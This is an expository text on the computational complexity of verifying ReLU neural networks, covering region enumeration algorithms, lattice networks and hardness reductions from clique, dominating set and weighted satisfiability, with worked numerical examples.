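Their algorithm lists the cells by reverse search, a technique of Avis and Fukuda. The search starts in one cell and crosses one hyperplane at a time into neighbouring cells. A rule based on the numbering of the hyperplanes gives each cell a single route, so the search never visits a cell twice and doesn't need to store the cells it has visited. It solves on the order of d·n^(d+1)/d! linear programs to list the cells.

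If the permitted inputs form a box, we can find the network's maximum without linear programs. The network is affine on each cell, so its maximum over the box occurs at a corner of some cell. Each corner is a point where d of the hyperplanes and box faces meet, so it is enough to evaluate the network at all such points inside the box. Soltanalian did this for networks with three inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The 32 planes and the six faces of the box form C(38, 3) = 8,436 triples, and each triple that meets in a single point gives one candidate. On 44 networks, a mixed-integer programming solver found the same maxima to within 8 · 10^−15.

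### Cutting the regions layer by layer

In deeper layers, a neuron's pre-activation is affine only within each region defined by the preceding layers, so its boundary is no longer a single hyperplane and can bend between regions or break into separate pieces. Froese and colleagues handle this in the September 2026 version of their paper by treating each region separately. For each region, their algorithm stores the linear inequalities that describe it and an affine map that gives the next layer's pre-activations inside it.

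1. Start with one region, the whole input space, and the map W₁x + b₁.
2. Take a stored region. Each neuron of the next layer has an affine pre-activation there, so it defines a hyperplane. List the cells of these hyperplanes, recording for each cell the set I of active neurons.
3. For each cell, add its inequalities to those of the region: the pre-activation is at least 0 for neurons in I and at most 0 for the others.
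4. Discard the resulting piece if it is not full-dimensional, meaning that it is empty or has no interior.
5. Otherwise compute the piece's own affine map. Replace the pre-activations of inactive neurons by 0, multiply by the next weight matrix and add the next bias. Store the piece.
6. When every region has gone through steps 2 to 5, move on to the next layer. After the last hidden layer, the stored maps give the output of the network.

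Step 4 is necessary because the hyperplanes in step 2 extend over the whole space, so many of their cells lie outside the region or only touch its border. One linear program per cell checks whether some point satisfies all the inequalities strictly. Flat pieces can be discarded because the full-dimensional regions, together with their borders, already cover every input.

A small network from Serra and colleagues shows the steps at work. It has one input and a first layer with the neurons

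h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x).

The second layer has a single neuron, h₃ = max(0, 4h₁ + 2h₂ − 3). The first layer cuts the line into three regions at 0 and 1, and h₃ has a different pre-activation in each.

| Region after layer 1 | Pre-activation of h₃ | Zero at | Regions after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | −2x − 1 | −½ | x ≤ −½ and −½ ≤ x ≤ 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 2x − 1 | ½ | 0 ≤ x ≤ ½ and ½ ≤ x ≤ 1 |
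| x ≥ 1 | 4x − 3 | ¾ | x ≥ 1 |

In the last row, the zero lies outside the region x ≥ 1. The cell x ≤ ¾ does not intersect that region, so the algorithm discards it, leaving five regions. The third neuron is active both for x below −½ and for x above ½, whereas no first-layer neuron could be active on two separate intervals.

### The running time

Each layer cuts a stored region with n hyperplanes, which produce at most O(n^d) pieces, so there are O(n^(Ld)) regions after all L layers. Processing each region takes polynomial time because the entries of the affine maps are sums of products of weights, with one factor from each layer, so the lengths of the numbers only add up over the layers. The total running time is n^(Ld)·poly(N). For every fixed depth, verification is therefore in XP with parameter d.

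For two inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, the bound is 211² = 44,521 regions, compared with 2^40, or about 10^12, activation patterns. Serra and colleagues cite a 2014 construction by Montúfar and colleagues that gives a network of this size with at least 100 · 211 = 21,100 regions, so the true maximum is at least 47% of the bound. Any algorithm that visits every region therefore needs a running time close to the bound in the worst case, though an algorithm that skips most regions might be faster.

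A polynomial running time can still be impractical. With five inputs and one layer of 50 neurons, there are at most about 2.4 million regions, few enough for a computer to enumerate. With six such layers, the bound is about 1.8 · 10^38. If the depth can grow with the instance, the running time is no longer polynomial, even for a single input.

### From regions to an answer

Once the regions are known, solving one linear program for each pair of a region and an inequality of Q decides whether f(P) ⊆ Q, just as the 2^m algorithm does with activation patterns in place of regions. On a region R, the network equals the stored map Ax + a, so the program for the inequality vᵢ·y ≤ uᵢ maximizes vᵢ·(Ax + a) over all x in R ∩ P. If a program is infeasible, R and P do not intersect. If a program is unbounded, f(P) is not contained in Q. Otherwise, f(P) ⊆ Q holds exactly when no maximum exceeds its uᵢ.

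For example, suppose the small network above outputs h₃, and let P be the interval from −1 to 1. The maxima of f on the five regions, from left to right, are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the claim "f ≤ 1" is true. The claim "f ≤ 0.9" fails in the first region, at x = −1.

A classifier with ten labels needs nine inequalities to express that the correct label has the highest score. With two inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, verification then takes at most 9 · 44,521 = 400,689 linear programs. Froese and colleagues use the same procedure to compute the maximum of a network over a polyhedron and to decide whether a network outputs 0 on every input.

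*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related verifier that moves through a network's regions and lets the user choose a solver for the problem inside each one.

### Two-level lattice networks

For one special kind of deep network, the depth does not enter the exponent. A two-level lattice network computes

f(x) = max(g₁(x), …, g_q(x)), where each gⱼ(x) is the minimum of some of the functions ℓ₁(x), …, ℓ_p(x).

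The functions ℓᵢ are affine, and the same one may appear in several minima. The tent function from the first section has this form, since it equals max(min(x, 2 − x), 0), with p = 3 and q = 2. The second minimum is over the constant 0 alone.

A ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers as max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), and the minimum in a similar way. For p numbers, it applies this operation to pairs, then to pairs of the results, and so on, for about log₂ p rounds. The depth therefore grows with p and q, so the bound n^(Ld) is not polynomial for these networks.

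Ferlez and Shoukry avoid this problem by instead using the hyperplane where ℓᵢ(x) = ℓⱼ(x) for every pair of affine functions. The order of the functions is fixed inside each cell of this arrangement, so the same function is the smallest of its group throughout the cell, and the same group has the largest minimum. Therefore, f equals a single ℓᵢ there. As before, solving one linear program per cell and output inequality determines whether the claim holds. For the tent, the three pairs give x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2, the points where its slope changes.

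There are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of cells grows at most like p^(2d). Ferlez and Shoukry tested their program on random lattice networks with p = q between 8 and 64, and the running time grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of cells. All the networks had two inputs, so the experiment does not show how the time grows with d.

The exponent falls by half if the claim sets only a lower and an upper limit for each output. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) treats the two limits separately.

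The upper limit is easier to check, taking polynomial time even if the number of inputs is not fixed. The output exceeds b at a point exactly when all the functions in some group exceed b there, so finding such a point means solving one linear feasibility problem for each group. For "tent ≤ 0.9", the first group requires x > 0.9 and 2 − x > 0.9, which gives the same counterexamples as before.

The lower limit is harder to check. The output is below a at a point exactly when every group contains a function that is below a there. If each group has two functions, there are 2^q ways to pick one from each. We don't need to try them all, because only the p hyperplanes ℓᵢ(x) = a matter. Within each cell they form, the same functions are below a everywhere, so we can check the groups one by one. With 64 functions and two inputs, there are at most 2,081 such cells, while the hyperplanes for all pairs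 of functions could form up to 2,033,137.

If the number of inputs is not fixed, checking the lower limit is NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable gets an input xᵢ, and the functions ½ − xᵢ and xᵢ − ½ represent the variable and its negation. The functions for each clause's literals form a group. If xᵢ > ½ means that the variable is true, a function is negative only if its literal is true. The network therefore has a negative output somewhere exactly when some assignment makes a literal true in every clause.

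In tests on synthetic lattice networks, Fast BATLLNN was 400 to 1,900 times faster than leading general-purpose verifiers. Those verifiers were not designed to use the lattice structure, so the comparison measures the speedup from using it and gives little evidence about other networks.

Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but the conversion can make the network exponentially larger. Ferlez and Shoukry note that some deep networks are made up of exponentially many different affine functions, and a lattice network must contain each of them explicitly. Verification is then polynomial only in the size of the larger network. They suggest designing controllers as lattice networks from the start. For a linear system with such a controller, the next state is also an affine function of the current state inside each cell, so the same linear programs can decide whether the system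 ever leaves a safe set.

### When the inputs span fewer dimensions

The exponent depends on the dimension of the permitted set P, which may be much smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose P lies in a k-dimensional affine subspace, such as a line (k = 1) or a plane (k = 2). Every point of the subspace can be written as x₀ + Bt, where x₀ is a fixed point, B a matrix with k columns and t a list of k numbers. The pre-activations of the first layer are then

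W₁(x₀ + Bt) + b₁ = (W₁B)t + (W₁x₀ + b₁).

If the smallest affine subspace containing P has dimension k, we can rewrite the network as one with k inputs by changing only its first layer. The running time then falls to n^(Lk)·poly(N). We can call k the effective dimension of the query. It is easy to find because linear programs can identify the inequalities of P that hold with equality at all its points, and these equalities define the subspace.

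The clearest application is a query in which only a few known inputs vary. For example, a bank may want to know whether some combination of income and loan amount would change its decision about an applicant, with the other 48 entries of the application held fixed. The network has 50 inputs, but the effective dimension is 2 because the fixed inputs only change the biases of the first layer.

All the inputs can also vary, as long as they vary together. For example, brightening a photograph by adding the same number to every pixel produces images that lie on a line. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has at most 101² = 10,201 regions along that line, regardless of the photograph's resolution.

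Verification takes more work if we don't know in advance which inputs will change. If an attacker may change any three pixels of a 784-pixel image, there are C(784, 3), or about 80 million, subspaces to check. This is still polynomial for a fixed number of pixels, but not if every pixel may change a little, as in the usual robustness question. The permitted set is then a box of full dimension, and shrinking the box does not lower its dimension.

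A similar saving is possible if the first weight matrix has low rank r, meaning that the first layer's pre-activations depend on only r independent combinations of the inputs. Serra and colleagues prove that r then replaces d in the formula for the number of cells. The later layers depend on the input only through these combinations, so the regions of the whole network can also be listed in r dimensions.

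### Why curved surfaces do not help

Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface inside the input space. Photographs of faces, for instance, vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The argument above doesn't justify replacing d with the dimension of this surface, because it requires a flat subspace, and a curved surface of low dimension may not fit into any flat subspace smaller than the whole space.

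For example, a single number t describes each point on the curve (t, t², …, t^d), but no hyperplane contains even a short piece of the curve, because a hyperplane would give a polynomial equation in t with at most d solutions. Any polyhedron that contains such a piece is therefore full-dimensional. Restricting the question to the curve itself does not make the method work, because inside a region the network is affine in x but not in t, so maximizing it along the curve is not a linear program. Data that lie only near a surface are also a problem, because even a thin layer around a flat surface is full-dimensional.

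*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) proposes reducing the input dimension by changing the network. Each input first goes through principal component analysis, which finds the k directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest of the input. The first layer then depends on only k combinations of the inputs, so verification is k-dimensional even for a full box of perturbations. The guarantee applies only to the altered classifier, so the method is useful only if the change reduces accuracy very little.

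## Can the number of inputs be removed from the exponent?

For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, visiting every linear region takes n^d·poly(N) time. An FPT algorithm would take g(d)·poly(N) time, so the exponent of n would not depend on d. With five inputs, widening the layer from 100 to 1,000 neurons multiplies n^d by 100,000, but it would multiply the running time of an FPT algorithm that is linear in n by only 10.

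The number of inputs, d, cannot be removed from the exponent unless FPT = W[1]. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow at least linearly with d, so enumerating the regions is close to optimal in the worst case.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella raised the question after proving that positivity is NP-hard for one hidden layer. Their proof did not settle it because it requires networks with a growing number of inputs. There was some reason to hope for a fast algorithm, since they had found one for a related problem, deciding in (d + 1)^d·poly(N) time whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. They and Christoph Hertrich posed the positivity question as an open problem at COLT 2025, a conference on learning theory. Froese and colleagues answered it in September 2025 by releasing the hardness proof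 that they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Cliques with one node of each colour

The proof is a reduction from multicoloured clique. An instance is a graph in which each node has one of k colours, and the question is whether it contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another.

This problem is as hard as ordinary clique. To look for an ordinary clique of size k, we make k copies of every node, one in each colour, and join two copies of different colours if the original nodes share an edge. The new graph has a multicoloured clique exactly when the old one has a clique of size k. It has k times as many nodes, but k stays the same, so both W[1]-hardness and the lower bound on the running time carry over from clique.

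The colours help because they divide the search into k separate choices, one per colour, and a network can represent each choice by the value of one input. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and ten colours, the network then needs only ten inputs.

### Numbering the nodes so that sums identify pairs

Each node gets a whole number, and setting the input x_c to a node's number chooses that node for colour c. The network has to test whether the chosen nodes are joined. This is awkward with only one hidden layer, because each neuron receives a single weighted sum of the inputs and no later layer can combine the results of two tests. To test a pair of colours r and l, Froese and colleagues use the sum x_r + x_l.

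The sum must then identify the two chosen nodes. If the red nodes had the numbers 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, a sum of 5 could mean 1 and 4 or 2 and 3, and the network could not distinguish an edge from a missing edge. The numbers therefore come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

We can build a Sidon set by starting with 1 and repeatedly adding the smallest number that doesn't create a repeated sum. This gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 and so on. Once the set has j numbers, a new number creates a repeated sum only if it equals a + b − c or (a + b)/2 for some numbers a, b and c already in the set. This rules out at most j^3 values, so the next number is at most j^3 + 1. A graph with v nodes therefore needs no number above v^3.

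Powers of two would also have distinct sums, but they grow much faster. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, the largest power of two would have 301 digits, while the Sidon numbers are at most a billion.

### The network

The network is a sum of two kinds of functions, and each of them takes three hidden neurons. For every node with number ω and colour c, it contains a narrow copy of the tent function from the first section,

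max(0, 8(x_c − ω) + 1) − max(0, 16(x_c − ω)) + max(0, 8(x_c − ω) − 1).

This tent has the value 1 at x_c = ω and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side. For every edge between a node of colour r and a node of colour l, whose numbers add up to σ, the network contains the function

max(0, 4(x_r + x_l − σ) + 1) − max(0, 8(x_r + x_l − σ)) + max(0, 4(x_r + x_l − σ) − 1).

The graph of this function over the plane of x_r and x_l is a ridge. The function equals 1 along the whole line x_r + x_l = σ and falls to 0 where the sum differs from σ by 1/4.

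For a graph with node set V and edge set E, the network has 3(|V| + |E|) hidden neurons and k inputs. Its output is always between 0 and k + C(k, 2). The numbers of two nodes differ by at least 1, so at most one tent per colour is above 0 at any input. Similarly, at most one ridge per pair of colours is above 0. Each of the k colours and each of the C(k, 2) pairs of colours contributes at most 1 to the output.

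### A graph with six nodes

In an example with three colours, nodes 1 and 2 are red, nodes 4 and 8 are green, and nodes 13 and 21 are blue. The edges are 1–4, 1–13 and 4–13, which form a multicoloured clique. The network has three inputs and 3 · (6 + 3) = 27 hidden neurons, and its ridges lie at x₁ + x₂ = 5, x₁ + x₃ = 14 and x₂ + x₃ = 17.

At the input (1, 4, 13), all three tents and all three ridges have the value 1, so the output is 6, the largest possible value.

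Replacing the edge 4–13 with 8–13 moves the last ridge to x₂ + x₃ = 21. The graph then no longer has a clique, because node 1 is joined to node 4 but not to node 8. The table gives the output of both networks at three inputs.

| Input | Tents at 1 | Pair sums | Output with 4–13 | Output with 8–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 13) | 3 | 5, 14, 17 | 6 | 5 |
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 9, 14, 21 | 4 | 5 |
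| (−1, 6, 15) | 0 | 5, 14, 21 | 2 | 3 |

For the second graph, no input gives an output above 5. The last row shows why the network needs the tents. The input (−1, 6, 15) lies on all three ridges of the second graph, although none of its entries is the number of a node. Without the tents, the network would reach its full value there and wrongly indicate a clique.

### Why an output near the maximum gives a clique

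The example at (1, 4, 13) illustrates one direction of the proof. If the graph has a multicoloured clique, setting each input to the number assigned to the clique's node of the corresponding colour makes every contribution equal to 1, so the output is k + C(k, 2).

For the other direction, suppose that some input x gives an output above k + C(k, 2) − 1. The k colours and C(k, 2) pairs of colours contribute at most 1 each, so each must contribute a positive amount. Hence each x_c lies within 1/8 of the number ω_c of some node of colour c. We must show that these k nodes are joined to one another.

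For any two colours r and l, x_r and x_l are less than 1/8 away from the node numbers ω_r and ω_l respectively, so x_r + x_l is less than 1/4 away from ω_r + ω_l. The ridges for these two colours also contribute a positive amount, so x_r + x_l is less than 1/4 away from the sum σ of some edge. Two whole numbers that are both less than 1/4 away from the same point must be equal, so ω_r + ω_l = σ. In a Sidon set only one pair has this sum, so the edge joins the two nodes we found. This holds for every pair of colours, so the nodes form a clique.

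The maximum is therefore k + C(k, 2) if there is a clique and at most k + C(k, 2) − 1 if there isn't. Inputs between the node numbers cannot narrow this gap, because a missing edge removes an entire ridge contribution.

### W[1]-hardness and the bound on the exponent

If we subtract k + C(k, 2) − 1 from the output bias, the network has a positive output exactly when the graph has a multicoloured clique. In the example, we subtract 5, which leaves a maximum output of 1 for the first graph and 0 for the second.

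The construction takes polynomial time and produces a network with k inputs, so it is a parameterized reduction from multicoloured clique to positivity with parameter d. Positivity is therefore W[1]-hard in d for networks with one hidden layer, and verification is coW[1]-hard.

The lower bound on the exponent follows because d equals k and the network's size N is polynomial in the graph's number of nodes v. An algorithm that decides positivity in time ρ(d)·N^o(d), for any function ρ, would find cliques in time ρ(k)·v^o(k), which is impossible under the ETH. The reduction starts from clique, so the clique hypothesis from the first section can replace the ETH.

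Both results hold for every fixed depth, because an extra hidden layer can use two neurons to pass on any number z unchanged as max(0, z) − max(0, −z). Deeper networks are even hard for higher levels of the W-hierarchy.

### Removing the biases

The network uses large biases to place its tents and ridges, and the interesting inputs may be far apart, with entries as large as v^3. Verification is still hard on a small box around a single input. As the first section explained, hardness carries over to tiny boxes if it holds for networks without biases, and Froese and colleagues remove the biases by adding one input y.

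The construction multiplies each hidden-layer bias by the new input y, which turns the bias into an ordinary weight on y. It replaces the output bias b with b·|y|, which takes two more hidden neurons because |y| = max(0, y) + max(0, −y). Let g be the original network after the subtraction in its output bias, and let h be the new network. Then h(x, 1) = g(x).

Since h has no biases, its output scales with its input, so h(x, y) = y·g(x/y) for y > 0. This is positive for some x exactly when g is positive somewhere.

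Negative values of y need more care, and they are the reason for the absolute value. With −5y in place of −5|y| in the example, the last term would be +5 at y = −1. The tents and ridges never go below 0, so the output would be at least 5 with or without a clique. With |y|, the network is symmetric, meaning that h(−x, −y) = h(x, y). To see why, note that changing the sign of the whole input changes the sign of every pre-activation z, and that max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. The output therefore changes by the weighted sum of the pre-activations themselves. For each tent this sum is

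(8(x_c − ωy) + y) − 16(x_c − ωy) + (8(x_c − ωy) − y) = 0,

and the same cancellation occurs for each ridge. Negative values of y thus produce nothing that positive values don't.

Finally, at y = 0 each tent becomes max(0, 8x_c) − max(0, 16x_c) + max(0, 8x_c), which is 0 for every x_c. The ridges vanish in the same way, so h(x, 0) = 0.

In the six-node example, the new network has four inputs and 29 hidden neurons. For the graph with a clique, the network outputs 1 at (1, 4, 13, 1) and 0.001 at (0.001, 0.004, 0.013, 0.001).

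The number of inputs rises only from k to k + 1, so W[1]-hardness and the bound on the exponent both hold for networks without biases. They therefore also hold for verification on an arbitrarily small box. Networks without biases can also be described geometrically using polytopes, which makes this version of the result useful outside machine learning.

### Small and sparse weights do not help

Unlike some hardness proofs, this one does not depend on weights with very many digits or on neurons that each use all the inputs. Before the biases are removed, each hidden neuron has one or two nonzero weights, and these are 4, 8 or 16. The biases are at most about 16v^3 for a graph with v nodes, which is 34 bits when v is 1,000. Removing the biases adds one more weight of that size to each neuron. Froese and colleagues conclude that assuming small, sparse weights does not make the problem easier,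 even for a single hidden layer.

Although each neuron reads few inputs, each input feeds many neurons: three for every node of its colour and three for every edge that ends in its colour. This is unavoidable, because if each input fed at most c neurons, at most cd neurons could depend on the input, and trying their activation patterns would take 2^(cd)·poly(N) time. Positivity would then be FPT in d for fixed c.

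### Approximating the maximum

The same construction shows that, unless FPT = W[1], no FPT algorithm can even approximate a network's maximum over a polyhedron to within any fixed factor. Froese, Grillo and Skutella had already shown that this approximation is NP-hard.

Consider the network h without biases on a box that contains the origin and all the points (ω₁, …, ω_k, 1), where each ω_c is the number of a node of colour c. If the graph has no clique, the maximum over the box is exactly 0, attained at the origin. If there is a clique, the maximum is at least 1. An algorithm that guarantees an answer within a factor of 1,000 must return 0 in the first case and at least 0.001 in the second, so it can be used to detect a clique. The same argument works for any larger factor, even one that grows with the size of the network. The bound on the exponent applies here too, so under the ETH no algorithm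 achieves any such factor in time ρ(d)·N^o(d).

This result is strong because it measures error relative to a maximum that may be 0, but it is less informative about error on an absolute scale. Before any subtraction from the output bias, the clique network's outputs lie between 0 and k + C(k, 2), and the maximum outputs in the two cases differ by at least 1. For k = 10, the maximum is 55 in one case and at most 54 in the other. An algorithm whose error is always below ½ would distinguish the cases, but one whose error may reach 5% of the output's range would not. The reduction therefore doesn't rule out a fast algorithm with the larger error.

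### What the lower bound leaves possible

The lower bound excludes only exponents that grow more slowly than d, so an algorithm running in time n^(d/2)·poly(N) would be consistent with everything above. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, n^d is 10^20 and n^(d/2) is 10^10. At a billion steps a second, the first would take about 3,000 years and the second ten seconds.

Froese and colleagues leave open whether some algorithm runs in time O(n^(cd)) for a constant c below 1. Their reduction could not rule out c = ½ even if finding a clique of size k in a graph with v nodes required v^k steps. Such a graph can have close to v^2/2 edges, and the reduction uses three neurons for each edge, so the network's width n can be on the order of v^2. In that case, v^k is only about n^(k/2). Proving a sharper bound would require a reduction that uses fewer neurons or starts from a different problem.

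The lower bound also does not rule out fast verification for a particular small number of inputs. With two inputs, for example, a layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 regions.

### When an attacker chooses which inputs to change

The previous section considered an attacker who may choose any k of a network's d inputs and change them. For fixed depth L, checking every set of k positions separately takes at most d^k·n^(Lk)·poly(N) time. The factor d^k comes from choosing the positions, and n^(Lk) comes from choosing the new values, so k appears in both exponents.

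The clique network shows that we can't remove k from the exponent altogether. It has only k inputs, so an attacker who may change k inputs can change all of them. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard even when there is only one set of positions to choose. This leaves open whether choosing the positions is a separate source of difficulty.

To isolate the choice of which inputs to change, suppose each input is either 0 or 1, so that changing it means flipping it. If we know the k positions that may change, we can test all 2^k combinations, which is an FPT algorithm in k. Any remaining hardness must come from not knowing the positions.

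*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem as a way of explaining a classifier's decisions. A rejected applicant, for example, may want to know the smallest change that would reverse the decision. In the paper, the *minimum change required* query is to decide, given a classifier with 0–1 inputs, an input x and a number k, whether flipping at most k entries of x changes the classifier's answer. A ReLU network's answer is 1 if its output is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

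The query is easy for a classifier without hidden layers. Flipping an input changes the weighted sum by a fixed amount, regardless of the other inputs. An algorithm can therefore answer the query by ranking the inputs by how far a flip moves the sum towards the threshold, flipping the top k, and checking whether the output changes.

With hidden layers, the query is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues prove this by a reduction from vertex cover, which is FPT, so the reduction gives no evidence that the query is hard when k is small. To give such evidence, they use W(Maj), a relative of the W-hierarchy whose circuits consist only of majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

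Their theorem covers networks in which the number of digits of each weight and bias is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. For every t ≥ 1, the query with parameter k is W(Maj)[t]-hard for such networks with 3t + 3 layers, and it belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. They count the output as a layer, so the networks have five hidden layers when t = 1. In earlier work on majority circuits, Michael Fellows and three co-authors showed that W(Maj)[1] equals W[1]. The query is therefore W[1]-hard for networks with five hidden layers, even if their weights are small.

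Barceló and colleagues mainly wanted to compare shallow and deep networks. If all levels of the W(Maj) hierarchy are different, their theorem implies that the query is strictly harder for networks with 35 hidden layers than for networks with five.

One hidden layer is already enough for hardness, and a short reduction from dominating set shows it. Given a graph, let the network have one input x_u for each node u, and let S_w(x) be the sum of the inputs that belong to w and its neighbours. The network computes

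f(x) = ½ − Σ_w max(0, 1 − S_w(x)),

with one hidden neuron for each node w. The attacker starts from the input in which every entry is 0, where the output is negative, and may change at most k entries.

If the graph has a dominating set of size k, the attacker changes the inputs for its nodes to 1. Every S_w is then at least 1, and the output rises to ½. Conversely, suppose the attacker reaches an output of at least 0. Then no term of the sum exceeds ½, so every S_w is at least ½. At least one input in each S_w must have changed, so the changed nodes dominate the graph. The argument also works if the attacker can give the changed inputs any real values, because it doesn't assume that they are 0 or 1.

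For example, in a row of four nodes, each joined to the next, changing only the second input to 1 covers the first three nodes but not the fourth, so the output is ½ − 1 = −½. Changing the second and third inputs to 1 covers all four nodes, so the output is ½.

Dominating set is W[2]-complete, so finding a successful attack on at most k unknown positions is W[2]-hard in k for networks with one hidden layer. When the positions are known and the inputs are real numbers, the proven hardness is only W[1], and Froese and colleagues say they don't know whether it is also W[2]-hard. A textbook reduction turns clique into dominating set without changing k, so under the clique hypothesis, no algorithm finds the attack on unknown positions in time ρ(k)·N^o(k). For an image with 784 black or white pixels and k = 10, trying every set of positions means testing about 2.3 · 10^22 sets.

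## How does depth change the difficulty?

Extra hidden layers make verification harder, whether the depth L is fixed or can grow. For each fixed L, positivity with parameter d is W[L]-hard, so every added layer raises the proven hardness by one level of the W-hierarchy. If the depth can grow with the instance, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. Froese and colleagues prove both results in the September 2026 version of their paper. They also show that, under the ETH, no algorithm can improve the Ld in the exponent of region enumeration's running time to L + d.

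### Formulas with several levels

The previous section covered L = 1 with a reduction from clique. Two or more hidden layers allow a simpler proof that starts from Boolean formulas instead of graphs, because later layers can combine the results of earlier tests.

A formula is t-normalized if it has t alternating levels of ANDs and ORs, with an AND on the outside. For t = 2 it is an AND of ORs of literals, and for t = 3 it is an AND of ORs of ANDs of literals. The weighted satisfiability problem is to decide whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables, where k is the parameter. Each AND or OR may have any number of parts, so each level counts as one large gate and the problem belongs to W[t]. For even t, it remains W[t]-hard when the formula contains no negations. Dominating set, described in the first section, is an example with t = 2.

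A network with one input per variable could easily evaluate the formula, but a parameterized reduction must bound the number of inputs in terms of k. Froese and colleagues therefore use k inputs, each of which is the number of a true variable. For example, with k = 2, the input (2, 4) makes variables 2 and 4 true and all others false.

### One hidden layer per level

The first hidden layer decodes these numbers. For each input x_c and each variable i, three neurons form the narrow tent from the previous section, centred at i. The tent is 1 at x_c = i and 0 when x_c is at least 1/8 away from i. Variable i counts as true if at least one of its k tents is positive.

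Each further layer computes one level of the formula, starting from the innermost. Let S be the sum of the values that enter a gate. For a gate with m parts, the two kinds of gate are

OR = max(0, S) − max(0, S − 1),

AND = max(0, S − m + 1) − max(0, S − m).

The OR equals S until S reaches 1, then stays at 1, so it is positive exactly when at least one of its parts is. The AND is positive only if S exceeds m − 1, which requires all m parts to be positive because no part is larger than 1. The next layer's weighted sums perform the subtractions.

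The outermost AND doesn't need a hidden layer, because the output neuron can compute S − m + 1 directly. A t-normalized formula therefore takes one hidden layer for decoding and t − 1 for the other levels, so L = t. For example, four hidden layers compute tents, ORs, ANDs and ORs, in that order, and the output neuron computes the outermost AND.

As a small example with two hidden layers, take k = 2 and the formula

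(z₁ or z₂) and (z₂ or z₃ or z₄) and (z₄ or z₅).

The output is the sum of the three OR values minus 2.

| Input | Sums in the three ORs | OR values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 5) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 4.05) | 1, 1.6, 0.6 | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.6 |

The input (2, 2) shows why an OR's output must be capped at 1. Without the cap, the first two ORs would contribute 2 each and the output would be 2, although z₂ alone does not satisfy the last OR.

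If some assignment with k true variables satisfies the formula, the input that lists these variables gives the output 1. Conversely, suppose some input gives a positive output. Then every OR in the outermost AND is positive, so each has a positive part. If that part is an AND, all its parts are positive, and so on down to the tents. The variables with a positive tent therefore satisfy the formula. There are at most k of them, because each of the k numbers in the input is close to at most one whole number. If there are fewer than k, we can make other variables true until there are k, since a formula without negations stays true.

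The network has k inputs, 3kv neurons in the first layer and two neurons for each gate in the later layers. The construction is therefore a parameterized reduction, and positivity with L hidden layers is W[L]-hard in d for every even L. Positivity remains W[L]-hard without biases. As before, an extra input y replaces the constant 1, but biases beyond the first hidden layer now become multiples of |y|.

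W[2]-hardness is stronger evidence against an FPT algorithm than W[1]-hardness. Even if clique had an FPT algorithm, positivity with two hidden layers would have one only if dominating set did too. But the lower bound on the running time is the same as for one hidden layer.

### Keeping the choices distinct at odd levels

For odd t ≥ 3, the W[t]-hard formulas that Froese and colleagues use contain only negated variables, so they get easier to satisfy as fewer variables are true. For example, "(not z₁ or not z₂) and (not z₁ or not z₃) and (not z₂ or not z₃)" allows no two variables to be true together, so it has no solution with k = 2. But the input (1, 1) makes only z₁ true, and (1.5, 2.5) makes no variable true, so both would satisfy the formula. For even t, selecting too few variables was not a problem because we could add more. For odd t, the network must check that the k inputs select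 k different variables. For each input, it adds up the tents of all v variables, which gives 1 only if the input is the number of a variable. For each pair of inputs with difference y, it computes min(1, |y|) = 1 − max(0, y + 1) + max(0, 2y) − max(0, y − 1), which is 0 if the inputs are equal and 1 if they are at least 1 apart. The later layers pass these values on unchanged, and the output neuron includes them in the outermost AND.

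Negation also creates a problem with values between 0 and 1. An input that is 1/16 away from a whole number gives a tent value of ½, so the variable and its negation would both be half true. Froese and colleagues therefore make each AND above the innermost level positive only if all its parts are above 1 − ε, where ε = 1/(M + 1) and M is the largest number of parts in any OR. With this change, the argument works for odd L too.

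### One input with many layers

With a single input, region enumeration takes n^L·poly(N) time, which is polynomial only if the depth L is bounded. No algorithm can decide positivity in polynomial time at unbounded depth unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one input.

The proof packs all k choices into one number. Number the variables from 0 to v − 1 and use the choices a₁, …, a_k as digits in base v:

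x = a₁ + a₂v + … + a_k·v^(k−1).

With ten variables, the choice of variables 2 and 3 becomes 23 = 2·10 + 3. The network recovers the digits one per hidden layer, starting with the leading digit. It uses the step function

step_s(x) = max(0, 2(x − s) + 1) − max(0, 2(x − s)),

which is 0 for x up to s − ½ and 1 from x = s onwards.

For x = 23, the first hidden layer computes the steps at 10, 20, …, 90. The steps at 10 and 20 equal 1 and the others equal 0, so they add up to the leading digit, 2. The next layer's weighted sums subtract 2·10 from x, leaving 3, and the steps at 1, 2, …, 9 then add up to 3. In every layer, a few extra neurons pass on the number still to be decoded and the digits already found.

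After k hidden layers, the digits 2 and 3 become the inputs to the network for the formula. The whole network has one input and L = k + t hidden layers.

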